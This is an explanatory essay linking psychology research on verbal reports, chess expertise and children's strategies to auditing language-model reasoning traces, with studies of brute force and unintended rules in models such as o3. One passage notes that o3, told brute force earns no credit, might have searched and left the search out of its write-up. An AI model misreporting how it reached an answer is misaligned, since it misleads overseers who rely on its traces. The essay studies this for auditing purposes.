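Memory experiments can test for recognition without asking people to describe their thinking. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a Class A player and a beginner a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

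If the master simply had a better memory, the advantage should have remained when the pieces were scrambled. Chase and Simon concluded that strong players store familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, as single units. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they had the players copy a position that stayed in view. Pieces placed after a single glance rarely came more than two seconds apart, so Chase and Simon treated a pause of two seconds or more in the memory task as a boundary between chunks.

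There is good evidence that the master was not relying on recall of particular games, though it comes from one player and nine further positions. He recognised the game in four of them, but did almost as well on the rest (79% of pieces correct) as on those four (83%). Later work also corrected the result for scrambled boards. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* reports that strong players keep a small advantage even there, and attributes it to the large number of chunks they hold in memory.

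These experiments show that masters have stored patterns, but not that they use them to choose moves. Chassy and Gobet describe more direct evidence from players who specialise in particular openings, the first phase of a game. These players remembered positions and solved problems better when the positions came from their own openings than from others, by about one standard deviation of skill.

Another approach is to give players too little time to search. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, analysed blitz chess tournaments, where a whole game takes about five minutes, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings. This suggests that fast processes such as recognition explain much of the difference between players.

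If every player became much weaker in blitz by the same amount, their order would stay the same and the correlation could still be perfect, so the 81% figure doesn't measure how much of a player's strength survives. Players who search well at normal speed may also search well at high speed. Burns also found that limiting the time narrowed the gaps between players, though less so at higher levels of skill, which indicates that slow search contributes something. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) examined playing strength directly. It found that a top grandmaster who played about six grandmasters at once, with little time for each move, performed only slightly below his normal rating. This avoids the problem with correlations but covers only one exceptional player.

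For a language model, the equivalent of blitz chess is a hard limit on tokens. Success under that limit is weaker evidence of recognition than it is for human players, because the network may do some look-ahead internally, as researchers have found in chess networks that choose a move in a single pass.

Chess games can also be used to estimate recall. Players memorise long sequences of opening moves. Chassy and Gobet call these compiled search, because other people did the analysis and the player learns only the result. They compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a database of known openings and recorded how far each game followed it. Stronger players followed known sequences for longer, and the researchers estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. The point where a game leaves the database is an imperfect measure of recall, because a player may leave a known sequence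 out of ignorance or to surprise the opponent with a move prepared in advance. An auditor could compare a model's steps with published solutions in the same way, then check whether the model still reasons well after the two diverge.

### When an average describes nobody

Young children often add by counting up from the larger number. For 3 + 6, they think "6, 7, 8, 9". Psychologists call this the min strategy, because the number of counts equals the smaller (minimum) number. If children always use it, the time they take should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. Their times do follow this pattern, and for about 15 years researchers widely accepted that first and second graders add this way.

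In 1987 Robert Siegler timed children's additions and asked them how they had found each answer. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) reports that the averaged times reproduced the straight line seen before. But the children described five approaches, and most used at least three. They reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

The times supported the children's reports. The min model accounted for 86% of the variance in times on trials where children said they had counted up from the larger number, but less than 40% on trials where they reported any other strategy. A mixture of strategies can produce the straight line partly because children choose their strategy according to the problem. They tend to retrieve the answer from memory when both numbers are small and to count from one when both are large, so the average time rises as slower methods replace faster ones.

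The same thing can happen with a model's traces. Suppose a model solving the locker puzzle, with the token figures assumed earlier, uses the divisor argument in 70% of runs and writes out the simulation in the other 30%. The average trace would be 863 tokens for 100 lockers, about 10,700 for 1,000 and about 140,600 for 10,000. The average would look like brute force because it grows almost as steeply as the simulation alone. The median would look like insight because it would be 200 tokens at every size. An auditor could not tell from either figure that the model used two procedures.

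An auditor should therefore look at individual runs and sort them by some sign other than length, because groups sorted by length will differ in length whatever method the model used. Siegler sorted the trials by what the children said and then used the times as a separate check. An auditor could sort traces by whether the model lists individual lockers, and then see how the length of each kind grows with the size of the puzzle.

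Unusual problems can also make a mixture easier to see. Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds who did not yet use the min strategy seven additions a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered it. Problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one, raised the share of counting trials that used the min strategy from 15% to 65% within two sessions, and the change lasted after the easier problems returned. So a test designed to reveal a method can also teach it. A model with fixed weights won't learn permanently from a test, but earlier problems in a conversation can influence later ones, so auditors should start a fresh conversation for each problem.

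### What wrong answers have in common

Children's errors can point to the procedure they used, much as a wrongly listed locker does. In Siegler's example, children work out 8 × 4 by adding fours. If they lose count, they may add seven or nine fours and get 28 or 36. If they make a mistake in the addition, they may get 33. A child who guessed would have no particular reason to favour those numbers.

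However, children make the same kinds of error when they retrieve the answer from memory, and so do adults under time pressure. In Siegler's account, each answer a child states becomes associated with the problem, so a child who adds incorrectly can later recall the wrong answer from memory. An error may therefore reflect how the solver learned the answer rather than how it produces the answer now. This problem is greater with language models because their training data contain other people's mistakes.

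In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) recorded errors and the steps leading up to them in much more detail. They gave 260 people 75 ARC puzzles, which participants answered by colouring in a grid. The software logged and timed every change to the grid. In the larger of the two experiments, it also logged when participants switched to the screen with the examples. Accuracy averaged about 90% in a supervised group of 40 and about 80% in an online group of 220.

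On harder puzzles, people thought for longer before starting, and their solutions varied more. But many wrong answers were alike. The researchers counted an error as common if at least five people submitted the same wrong grid on their first attempt. Since these grids had up to 441 squares and ten possible colours, random slips are very unlikely to produce such agreement. It suggests that people inferred the same unintended rule, or at least misread the examples in the same way.

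People varied more in how they reached an answer than in the answer itself. Some went straight to their final grid, while others explored or partly started again. Ahn and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of changes a person made by the fewest that would have produced the same grid, whether or not it was correct. A high ratio may indicate trial and error, but clumsy mouse use also raises it. A low ratio doesn't establish insight, since a person can try several rules mentally before changing the grid.

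Ahn and colleagues excluded puzzles that participants in the online group solved without looking at the examples. These participants could not have inferred the rule in the intended way. Auditors can apply the same check to an AI system that has to open files. If it answers correctly without opening the file that contains the necessary facts, it must have found or guessed the answer some other way.

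### What people look at before they choose

Decision researchers turned this kind of check into a method. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson used a computer program called Mouselab, which presents options in a table but hides each entry behind a box. The person moves the mouse to a box to see its entry, and the program records which boxes the person opens, in what order and for how long.

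Suppose the table describes four flats by rent, size, noise and distance from work. One person opens all 16 boxes, one flat at a time, and weighs up all four facts about each flat. Another cares only about rent, so they open the four rent boxes and take the cheapest flat. They may well choose the same flat, but the records will show that they opened different boxes in a different order. To summarise the order, researchers count the moves between facts about the same flat, subtract the moves between flats on the same fact, and divide the result by the sum of the two counts. The first person scores +1 if they read each flat's facts in the same order, and the second scores −1.

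Payne, Bettman and Johnson used such records to show that people change their decision rule with the circumstances. In experiments published in 1988, people choosing between gambles under severe time pressure worked faster, concentrated on part of the information and shifted towards comparing the gambles one feature at a time.

The record shows what information a person acquired but not how they combined it. Someone who opens all 16 boxes flat by flat may be weighing every fact or just counting each flat's good points. The method can also change what it measures, because opening a box takes more effort than glancing at a number, so people may use less information.

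With eye-tracking, participants don't have to open boxes. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) used it in *Why good thoughts block better ones* to study the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea prevents people from finding a better one. They asked chess players to find the shortest forced checkmate in a position that had two. One was smothered mate, a well-known five-move sequence in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves.

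The players were candidate masters, about three standard deviations above average, and none of them found the three-move solution. Everyone in a second group of similar strength found it when one piece was moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. The players in the first group said they had noticed the familiar solution and were looking for a shorter one. But they looked mostly at the squares involved in the familiar solution and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one.

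Their reports may have been honest. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a later summary by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, argues that the first idea directs attention towards information that fits it, without the player noticing. It also reports an earlier experiment with stronger players, in which half of the international masters and 18% of the masters found the shorter solution despite the familiar one. All of them found it when the familiar solution, smothered mate, was no longer possible. The familiar idea had reduced their performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker.

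Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices on four similar problems. In one, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. These players kept looking at the area around that move throughout, while the nine experts who chose a better move gradually looked away. On average, the experts seemed to look away more than the novices did, but that difference came largely from those nine. Averaging gaze therefore raises the same problem Siegler identified with averaging solution times.

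In the other three problems, the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked elsewhere. The effect is therefore strongest when the familiar idea is good enough to keep. An auditor who checks only whether answers are acceptable is least likely to notice the effect in those cases.

Gaze is limited evidence of thought. Chase and Simon pointed out that eye movements show the general area a person is looking at, but not exactly which pieces they take in or what they learn from them. The finding still suggests a simple check for written traces. When a model writes that it will look for another approach, the auditor can check whether the following steps use any new facts or candidates, or restate the old solution.

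The table lists the measures used with people and their nearest counterparts in a language model.

| Measure in people | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Where the likeness breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to solve a problem | Tokens written, over all attempts | Training can change the length of a trace, and parallel work inside the network adds no tokens |
| Moves or positions mentioned while thinking aloud | Candidates tried in the trace | The model may leave out candidates or write down ones that played no part in its answer |
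| Performance in blitz chess | Accuracy under a hard limit on tokens | The limit restricts writing but not the computation behind each token |
| Memory for real and scrambled positions | Accuracy on familiar and scrambled versions of a problem | The model can consult the whole prompt throughout, so memory is not the bottleneck it is after a five-second view |
| Pauses between remembered pieces | Places where the model is unsure of the next token | Each token takes roughly the same computation, so a hard step causes no pause |
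| Shared errors | The same wrong answer in many runs | Runs of one model share the same weights and training, so they agree more readily than independent people |
| Order in which people open boxes | Log of the files and web pages the model opens | The model can open everything with one command, and facts already in the prompt leave no log |
| Gaze | Attention weights, the numbers that set how much each position draws on earlier ones | Many attention operations run at once, and a large weight doesn't show that the information affected the answer |

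## Using verbal reports and knowing when they fail

Several of the chess and arithmetic studies relied on what people said about their own thinking. Solution times supported the children's reports in Siegler's addition study, but chess players' gaze contradicted their claim to be looking for a new solution. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a theory of when such reports are good evidence, which they later expanded into a book, *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993). Their data are verbal protocols, records of what people say while solving a problem or just afterwards, which researchers then code for analysis.

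### What people can put into words

According to the theory, people can report what is in short-term memory, the small store that holds whatever they are attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time. They can report older thoughts only by retrieving them from long-term memory, and retrieval may fail or bring back something similar but wrong.

In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) give the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36, who says "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". These are intermediate results that passed through short-term memory. The person doesn't say how they knew that 4 × 6 is 24, because they retrieved that fact in one step and only the result reached short-term memory.

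Practice creates more gaps of this kind by making deliberate steps automatic. An automatic step is typically about ten times faster, and its intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory. In a 1935 experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same order. When an anagram had several solutions, they chose the one that fitted this order, but they didn't report noticing the pattern. An honest report can therefore leave out the rule a person is following.

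Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they first put an image or other non-verbal thought into words, which may slow them down but shouldn't change the course of their thinking. At Level 3, they select, describe or explain their thoughts, which can change how they solve the problem because it makes them attend to things they would otherwise ignore.

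Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith showed this effect in 1962 with the Tower of Hanoi. People who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions, and later did much better on a six-disk version. In a follow-up, people who gave their reasons silently also needed fewer moves, so the improvement came from looking for reasons rather than from speaking.

Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) tested the theory in a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud alone had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), though people tended to take longer. Performance improved when researchers also asked for explanations. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe an exception to the first result. Older adults who thought aloud during Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual patterns, gained the equivalent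 of 11 IQ points, and nobody has established why.

Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the procedure was unchanged. Allen Newell and Simon's study of logic proofs is better evidence. They compared seven people who thought aloud with 64 who worked silently, and both groups explored essentially the same steps, including the same dead ends, about equally often.

### From speech to evidence

The researcher asks people to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, without explaining it to anyone. Students in particular tend to explain anyway, so they first practise on simple problems such as the multiplication above. If they fall silent, the researcher only reminds them to keep talking.

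More specific questions can suggest the answer. Ericsson and Simon point out that a "yes" to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of X, because people can say yes without consulting their memory. Similarly, an auditor who asks a model whether it used the colour count on the chessboard tells it about the colour count by asking.

The researcher next transcribes the recording and divides it into segments, each containing roughly one thought. The categories for coding these segments should come from a task analysis, a list of the methods people could use and what each would lead them to say. Choosing the categories beforehand makes it harder to tailor them to a favoured theory. At least two people then code the segments independently, and the researcher reports how often they agree.

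The multiplication example shows why the task analysis matters. Someone could work out 24 × 36 by adding 4 × 36 and 20 × 36, or by adding 6 × 24 and 30 × 24. By coincidence, both routes involve carrying a 2 and give 144 and 720, so the four phrases fit either route. They are evidence against the shortcut of subtracting 36 from 25 × 36 = 900, because a person using it would be more likely to say "nine hundred".

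In the strictest form of the method, the researcher writes a model of the procedure, often as a computer program, and tests whether it predicts the person's next statement. A model of the long multiplication predicts that "seven twenty" will follow "one forty four". The researcher can then treat the protocol as data that a theory has to explain, like solution times, and does not have to assume that people are right about their own minds.

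Think-aloud protocols can also test whether people reached a correct answer the way researchers assume they did. Cognitive reflection tests use questions with a tempting wrong answer, and researchers usually assume that people who answer correctly stopped to reflect. One question says that Mary's father has five daughters, names four of them Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, and asks for the fifth. The tempting answer is Nunu, but the correct answer is Mary. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd and Sirota (2021) had people think aloud during a test of this kind. They found that 69–80% of correct answers involved reflection and 72–76% of the tempting wrong answers did not. The full study, *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), had 201 participants and reached the same overall conclusion. Some people who voiced no reflection may still have reflected, but a correct answer was only a rough guide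 to how people had reached it.

### When people explain their own behaviour

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), is the best-known case against verbal reports. They argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. When asked why they did something, people often name a cause that seems plausible, and they are right only when that cause happens to be the real one.

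One of their main examples is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and people had to tie them together. They easily found solutions such as using an extension cord, but Maier kept asking for another. The hard solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked around the room and casually set a cord swinging. They then typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

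When people were asked how they had thought of the solution, they said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also gave some people a decoy hint that he had found to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint credited the decoy and denied that the real one had helped.

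In one of their own experiments, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another experiment, 152 students read an emotional scene from a novel, with or without certain descriptive passages. Removing the passages made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet most students who had read the passages said the passages had increased the impact, and students who had read the shorter version predicted almost exactly the same effect. An outsider could therefore have given the same explanations as the readers. Auditors can make the same comparison by giving a second model only the question and the answer, and asking it how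 the first model got there. If the two explanations match, the first model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their evidence. They had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied an effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also questioned people seconds or minutes after the event, so they could not show that accurate reports are impossible under better conditions.

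Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these experiments asked for information that had never been in short-term memory. A shopper who sees the stockings in one order has no memory of choosing them in another, so she can only guess whether order mattered. They also noted that Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and the intermediate results of their thinking, which are the things Ericsson and Simon's theory says people can report.

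They also noted that in Maier's results, people who described the solution as arriving in a single step didn't remember the hint, but everyone who described several steps did. In the single-step cases, the sight of the moving cord may have led so directly to the solution that it left short-term memory before anyone could report it.

This explains why people left out the real hint, but not why they credited the decoy, which Ericsson and Simon don't discuss. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's rule that a protocol is reliable "only for what it positively contains", but the decoy reports contained a false cause. Their theory does allow for people filling gaps in memory by inference. This makes reports hard to rely on, because an inference can sound just like a memory, even to the person making it.

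### Children who used a shortcut before they reported it

The closest human parallel to auditing for insight is an experiment with problems of the form a + b − b. A child can solve 18 + 24 − 24 by adding and then subtracting, or can notice that the 24s cancel and answer 18. In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) used both what children said and how they behaved to measure which method they used on each problem.

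*From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) reports that the researchers tested 39 German second graders and set aside the eight who already used the shortcut in the first session. The other 31 took part in seven more weekly sessions. In four of these, half the children received only a + b − b problems, while the rest also received problems such as a + b − c, where nothing cancels.

After each problem, the children explained how they had solved it. The researchers counted an answer as a conscious use of the shortcut if it came within four seconds, the child showed no sign of calculating, and the child said they had neither added nor subtracted. If an answer met the first two conditions but the child said they had calculated it, the researchers counted it as an unconscious use. They counted an answer as ordinary computation only if it took at least eight seconds and the child's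 words and behaviour showed them adding and subtracting all three numbers.

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they used it consciously. Those who practised only on a + b − b used it unconsciously on 80% of the three trials just before they first reported it, compared with 9% of trials in the experiment as a whole. Answers took 12 seconds on average over the three trials before a child first used the shortcut unconsciously, and less than three seconds on that first use. The second figure is low partly because only answers within four seconds counted, but slightly faster arithmetic is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

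The times are good evidence that the children's reports were wrong, but weaker evidence that the children were unaware of the shortcut. Some may have noticed the cancellation but said they had calculated because they thought they were supposed to. Lack of vocabulary is a less likely explanation, since most children described the shortcut within five trials of first using it. In either case, the children had started using a structural fact while still describing the old procedure, which is what matters to an auditor.

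A computer simulation by Siegler and Roberto Araya suggests another explanation. In it, a strategy becomes reportable once the total time spent using it passes a threshold, so a very fast strategy must be used several times first. The unreported shortcuts occur when the shortcut interrupts a calculation already under way. If the same happens in children, those who say "I added and subtracted" may be describing the calculation they had started.

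Children could report the shortcut before they had fully mastered it. In the group that practised only on a + b − b, fewer than 35% of the children used it on each of the first four problems a week after first reporting it, though over 90% were using it again by the end of the session. This group was also more likely to turn the shortcut into an unintended rule, "answer with the first number", and apply it to new problems where it fails, such as a + b + b.

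### The feeling of insight

People can also report how close they feel to a solution. Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987) asked people to rate this every 15 seconds as they worked. On algebra and other problems that people solve in steps, the ratings rose gradually. On insight problems, they stayed low until shortly before the solution and then jumped. People could also predict which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight problems. Metcalfe had earlier found that a gradual rise on an insight problem tended to come before a wrong answer.

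An idea that feels sudden can still have developed through earlier steps. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1937 study by Helen Durkin in which people thought aloud while solving block puzzles. They occasionally reported a sudden insight, but the protocols always contained earlier steps leading up to it. By contrast, the children Siegler and Stern studied changed their behaviour abruptly, and their reports changed later.

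People can also have this feeling about wrong answers. Amory Danek and Jennifer Wiley (2017) asked people to explain magic tricks and found that some had an "aha" experience with a mistaken explanation. Hilary Grimmer and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced such false insights by showing people lists of related words, followed by anagrams that looked like another word on the same theme but didn't spell it. Some people gave that word and felt they had had an insight. The feeling is therefore evidence of how an answer seemed to arrive, but it doesn't establish that the person used a structural fact. "Aha" phrases in a model's trace are even weaker evidence that the model used one, until someone tests what effect those phrases have.

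### Applying the theory to a chain of thought

According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, verbal reports are most reliable when speaking doesn't affect the thinking it accompanies. A chain of thought doesn't meet this condition, because the model does part of its computation in the text. The same model answering without a chain of thought serves as the silent control group, and it often does worse on harder problems. Such a difference would count against a person's think-aloud protocol, but it can make a model's text better evidence, because any step the model needs to write down will appear there. This applies only to those steps, and other parts of the text may make no difference to the answer.

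The theory also requires a short-term memory whose contents people can put into words. A transformer has no obvious equivalent, since its internal activations contain thousands of numbers at each position and it can draw on all the earlier text. This design doesn't ensure that the model writes about whatever most influenced its answer. "I notice that the colours are unequal" may report a step in the computation or may just be a likely sentence in a solution to this puzzle.

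The account of automatic processes applies better to language models. When a network completes a computation between one token and the next, it leaves no written steps, just as a person who knows that 4 × 6 is 24 has no steps to report. This should happen most with short, familiar problems, so a trace is likely to be least informative on the kinds of problems the model has trained on most.

Ericsson and Simon warn against asking for explanations, but language models learn from textbooks and worked solutions, which people wrote to explain things. Later training can reward particular writing styles, and a prompt may also ask the model to justify each step. Ericsson and Simon observe that people thinking aloud mostly speak in fragments and rarely correct themselves, so a polished trace looks more like a Level 3 explanation. A fragmentary trace is not necessarily more faithful, though, because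 training can produce that style too.

How far an auditor can rely on a verbal report also depends on when the model writes it. A trace comes before the final answer, so it resembles thinking aloud, but the network may have determined the answer before writing most of the trace. An explanation requested afterwards resembles a retrospective report. Some systems also remove the trace before the next question, so the model has to explain its answer from the question and answer alone, as an outsider would.

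The requirement that reports agree with other behaviour applies to models with little change. An auditor could adapt Siegler and Stern's experiment by having a model solve a + b − b and a + b − c with longer and longer numbers, without writing any steps. If the model still gets a + b − b right at lengths where it usually fails a + b − c, it is probably not adding and subtracting on the first kind of problem, even if it later writes that it did. Including a + b + b would show whether it was just repeating the first number. The comparison uses accuracy rather than solution time because each token takes roughly the same computation whichever method the network uses.

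## Classifying the reasoning a model writes down

Researchers can code a model's written reasoning much as psychologists code a verbal protocol. The labels describe the method that appears in the text. To test whether the written steps caused the answer, researchers have to cut or alter the trace.

### Brainteasers with a short and a long solution

Han and colleagues classified solutions to brainteasers directly as brute force or creative. They collected the 250 mathematics puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that users of the puzzle website Braingle rated hardest. Students from a college mathematics club removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 mathematics puzzles and 236 logic puzzles. The puzzles need little specialist knowledge, and many have both a short creative solution and a long exhaustive one.

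Han and colleagues define brute force as simple, exhaustive search, and a creative solution as one that recasts the problem or finds a shortcut, so that little computation remains. They also list guess-and-check, code, and calculations that no person could feasibly do as typical signs of brute force. These signs are too broad, since a program that evaluates n(n + 1)/2 is code but doesn't search.

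OpenAI's o3 labelled each solution 1 for brute force or 0 for anything else, given the model's solution, the human solution from the website and some labelled examples. Seven models, including o3, solved the puzzles under a plain prompt and a strict prompt, each with and without a hint written for that puzzle. The plain prompt was a request for every reasoning step. The strict prompt added a warning that brute force, guesswork and unnecessary code would earn no credit. The table gives the percentage of solutions that o3 labelled as brute force.

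| Model | Maths, plain | Maths, strict | Maths, hint | Maths, strict and hint | Logic, plain | Logic, strict and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 36.4 | 35.6 | 38.4 | 35.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 37.6 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 33.6 | 32.8 | 28.4 | 32.4 | 30.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 35.6 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
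| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 14.4 | 16.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1 | 20.0 | 20.5 | 17.4 | 21.2 | 17.8 |
| o3 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 17.9 | 6.0 |

For o3 with the plain prompt, puzzles where the human solution did not use brute force account for 9.5 of the 13.0 percentage points in mathematics.

Han and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models rely on brute force less, but the table only partly supports this. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than the three distilled models, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, yet it had the highest brute-force rate in mathematics. R1's rate was half V3's, but R1 often gave a final answer with no working, and a judge can't detect brute force in those answers.

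Hints raised accuracy for most models, for example from 66.8% to 72.4% for R1 in mathematics. They had a mixed effect on how often models used brute force. With hints, o3's rate in logic fell from 17.9% to 9.4%, but R1's rate in mathematics rose slightly.

The strict prompt halved o3's brute-force rate in mathematics and left its accuracy at 79.6%. Perhaps o3 could already find creative solutions and used them when told to. Or it might have searched as before and omitted the search from its write-up, since it had been told that brute force would get no credit.

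o3's solution to one puzzle contains a little of both insight and brute force. Sue and Sandy each have a whole number of dollars, up to a million. Their statements imply that Sue has 7/5 as much as Sandy, and that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. With no special prompt, o3 worked out the ratio and then wrote that "a direct check shows" that Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615. As many as 142,857 pairs of amounts have the right ratio, and o3 did not explain how it had checked them.

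When told to avoid brute force, o3 turned the moving digit into an equation. If Sue's amount has n digits, starting with d and continuing with R, it equals d × 10<sup>n−1</sup> + R, and Sandy's equals 10R + d. Combining these with the ratio gives R = d(5 × 10<sup>n−1</sup> − 7)/65, which leaves about fifty combinations of n and d. This is a real insight, but the solution still needs a small search to rule out the other combinations, and o3 went straight to n = 6 and d = 5 without writing one down.

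Han and colleagues also asked why models resort to brute force when a creative solution exists. They had each model summarise the human solutions, reasoning that a model that can't follow an idea probably couldn't have found it. They report that models used brute force more often on the puzzles they summarised badly. In mathematics, this was true for 20 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt. R1 with a hint used brute force on 37.1% of the puzzles it summarised badly and 18.6% of the others. In logic, it was true for only 15 of 28, about what chance would produce.

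In a six-digit number puzzle, o3 missed a structural fact in a long clue. The clue describes adding the number to five rearrangements of itself. These are its other rotations, so every digit appears once in every place and the total is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. The human solution starts with this clue, which Han and colleagues consider by far the most informative, and quickly narrows the candidates to a few. o3 left the clue until last, so it had many more candidates to check. It then wrote out the six rotations of 416,723 and added them up to get 2,555,553, apparently without noticing that this is 111,111 × 23. Han and colleagues suspect that o3 puts off clues that look long or complicated, though one puzzle is weak evidence for a general habit.

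### Right answers with the wrong rule

A solution can be short, correct and free of brute force but still depend on an unintended rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked for such rules by asking models to state the rule behind each answer. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style puzzles, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside". As in ARC, the solver infers a rule from pairs of grids, then applies it to a new grid.

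The models were o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, they received each grid as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people saw the puzzles as images.

The coders sorted the rules into three classes. All three appeared in one puzzle, where the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest.

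- Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions. This is correct-intended, because it uses the concept the puzzle was built around.
- Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This is correct-unintended. It fits all the example pairs, but only by coincidence, since the colour numbers are arbitrary.
- o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects. This is incorrect, because it doesn't fit every example.

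Gemini's rule gave the wrong grid here, but unintended rules often give the right one. In another puzzle, the answer is the middle colour in a row. Claude's rule was to pick the second smallest of the colour numbers that occurred least often, which happened to be the right colour.

o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when it had text grids and a tool for running Python code, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% of people's. The figure for Gemini was also about 27%, and for Claude it was about 19%.

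The comparison with people is rough. Coders couldn't classify 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers, and leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%. People also saw colours instead of numbers, so they couldn't exploit the numbering. Beger and colleagues reply that the human comparison is secondary. Their main point is that high scores on the text version had led others to credit models with humanlike abstraction.

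The coding was fairly reliable. Four coders independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of coders agreed on an average of 84.8% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, averaged 0.70.

With images, the pattern reversed. o3 completed only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, and Gemini completed 5.8% correctly but stated the rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so they could find the intended rule and still draw the wrong grid. An auditor who looked only at the answers would overestimate how often o3 found the intended rule in text and underestimate it in images.

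The model states its rule in its answer rather than in its trace, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it. Over 90% did. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the model found the grid, but it could also have found the grid another way and then written a rule to fit.

A model's rule for the same puzzle could also change from one run to the next. When each model attempted 48 of the puzzles three times, its overall rates stayed about the same, but only 54–56% of puzzles received the same label every time. Inconsistent coding probably explains some of this but not all, because two coders reading the same rule agreed 85% of the time, while two runs on the same puzzle matched only 66–71% of the time. The 27% is a fair description of o3 over many puzzles, but a single label is weak evidence of how it would solve that puzzle again. Beger and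 colleagues did not test the newer models that have since superseded all three.

### Written habits and correct answers

Coders could save a lot of work if certain writing habits reliably indicated good reasoning. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) looked for nine such habits in 15,282 traces from 15 open models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked each habit as present or absent. The researchers then calculated each habit's "lift", the accuracy of traces with the habit minus the accuracy of traces without it.

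The table gives the results for five of the habits in the text-only models. The last column comes from a separate check on a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. The model wrote eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems, so the researchers could compare traces of the same problem and rule out differences in difficulty between problems.

| Habit | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Lift (points) | Difference on the same problem (points) |
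|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the right knowledge | 90.8% | 10.5% | +80.3 | +59.6 |
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Correcting an earlier step | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Considering alternatives | 62.7% | 61.7% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing doubt | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Reasoning models corrected themselves, considered alternatives and expressed doubt far more often than comparable models without reasoning training, but they were no better at matching their confidence to their reasoning. The habits that training increased most therefore look careful but have little connection with being right. The models were small, but seven frontier models showed a similar ranking in their visible answers to hard science questions.

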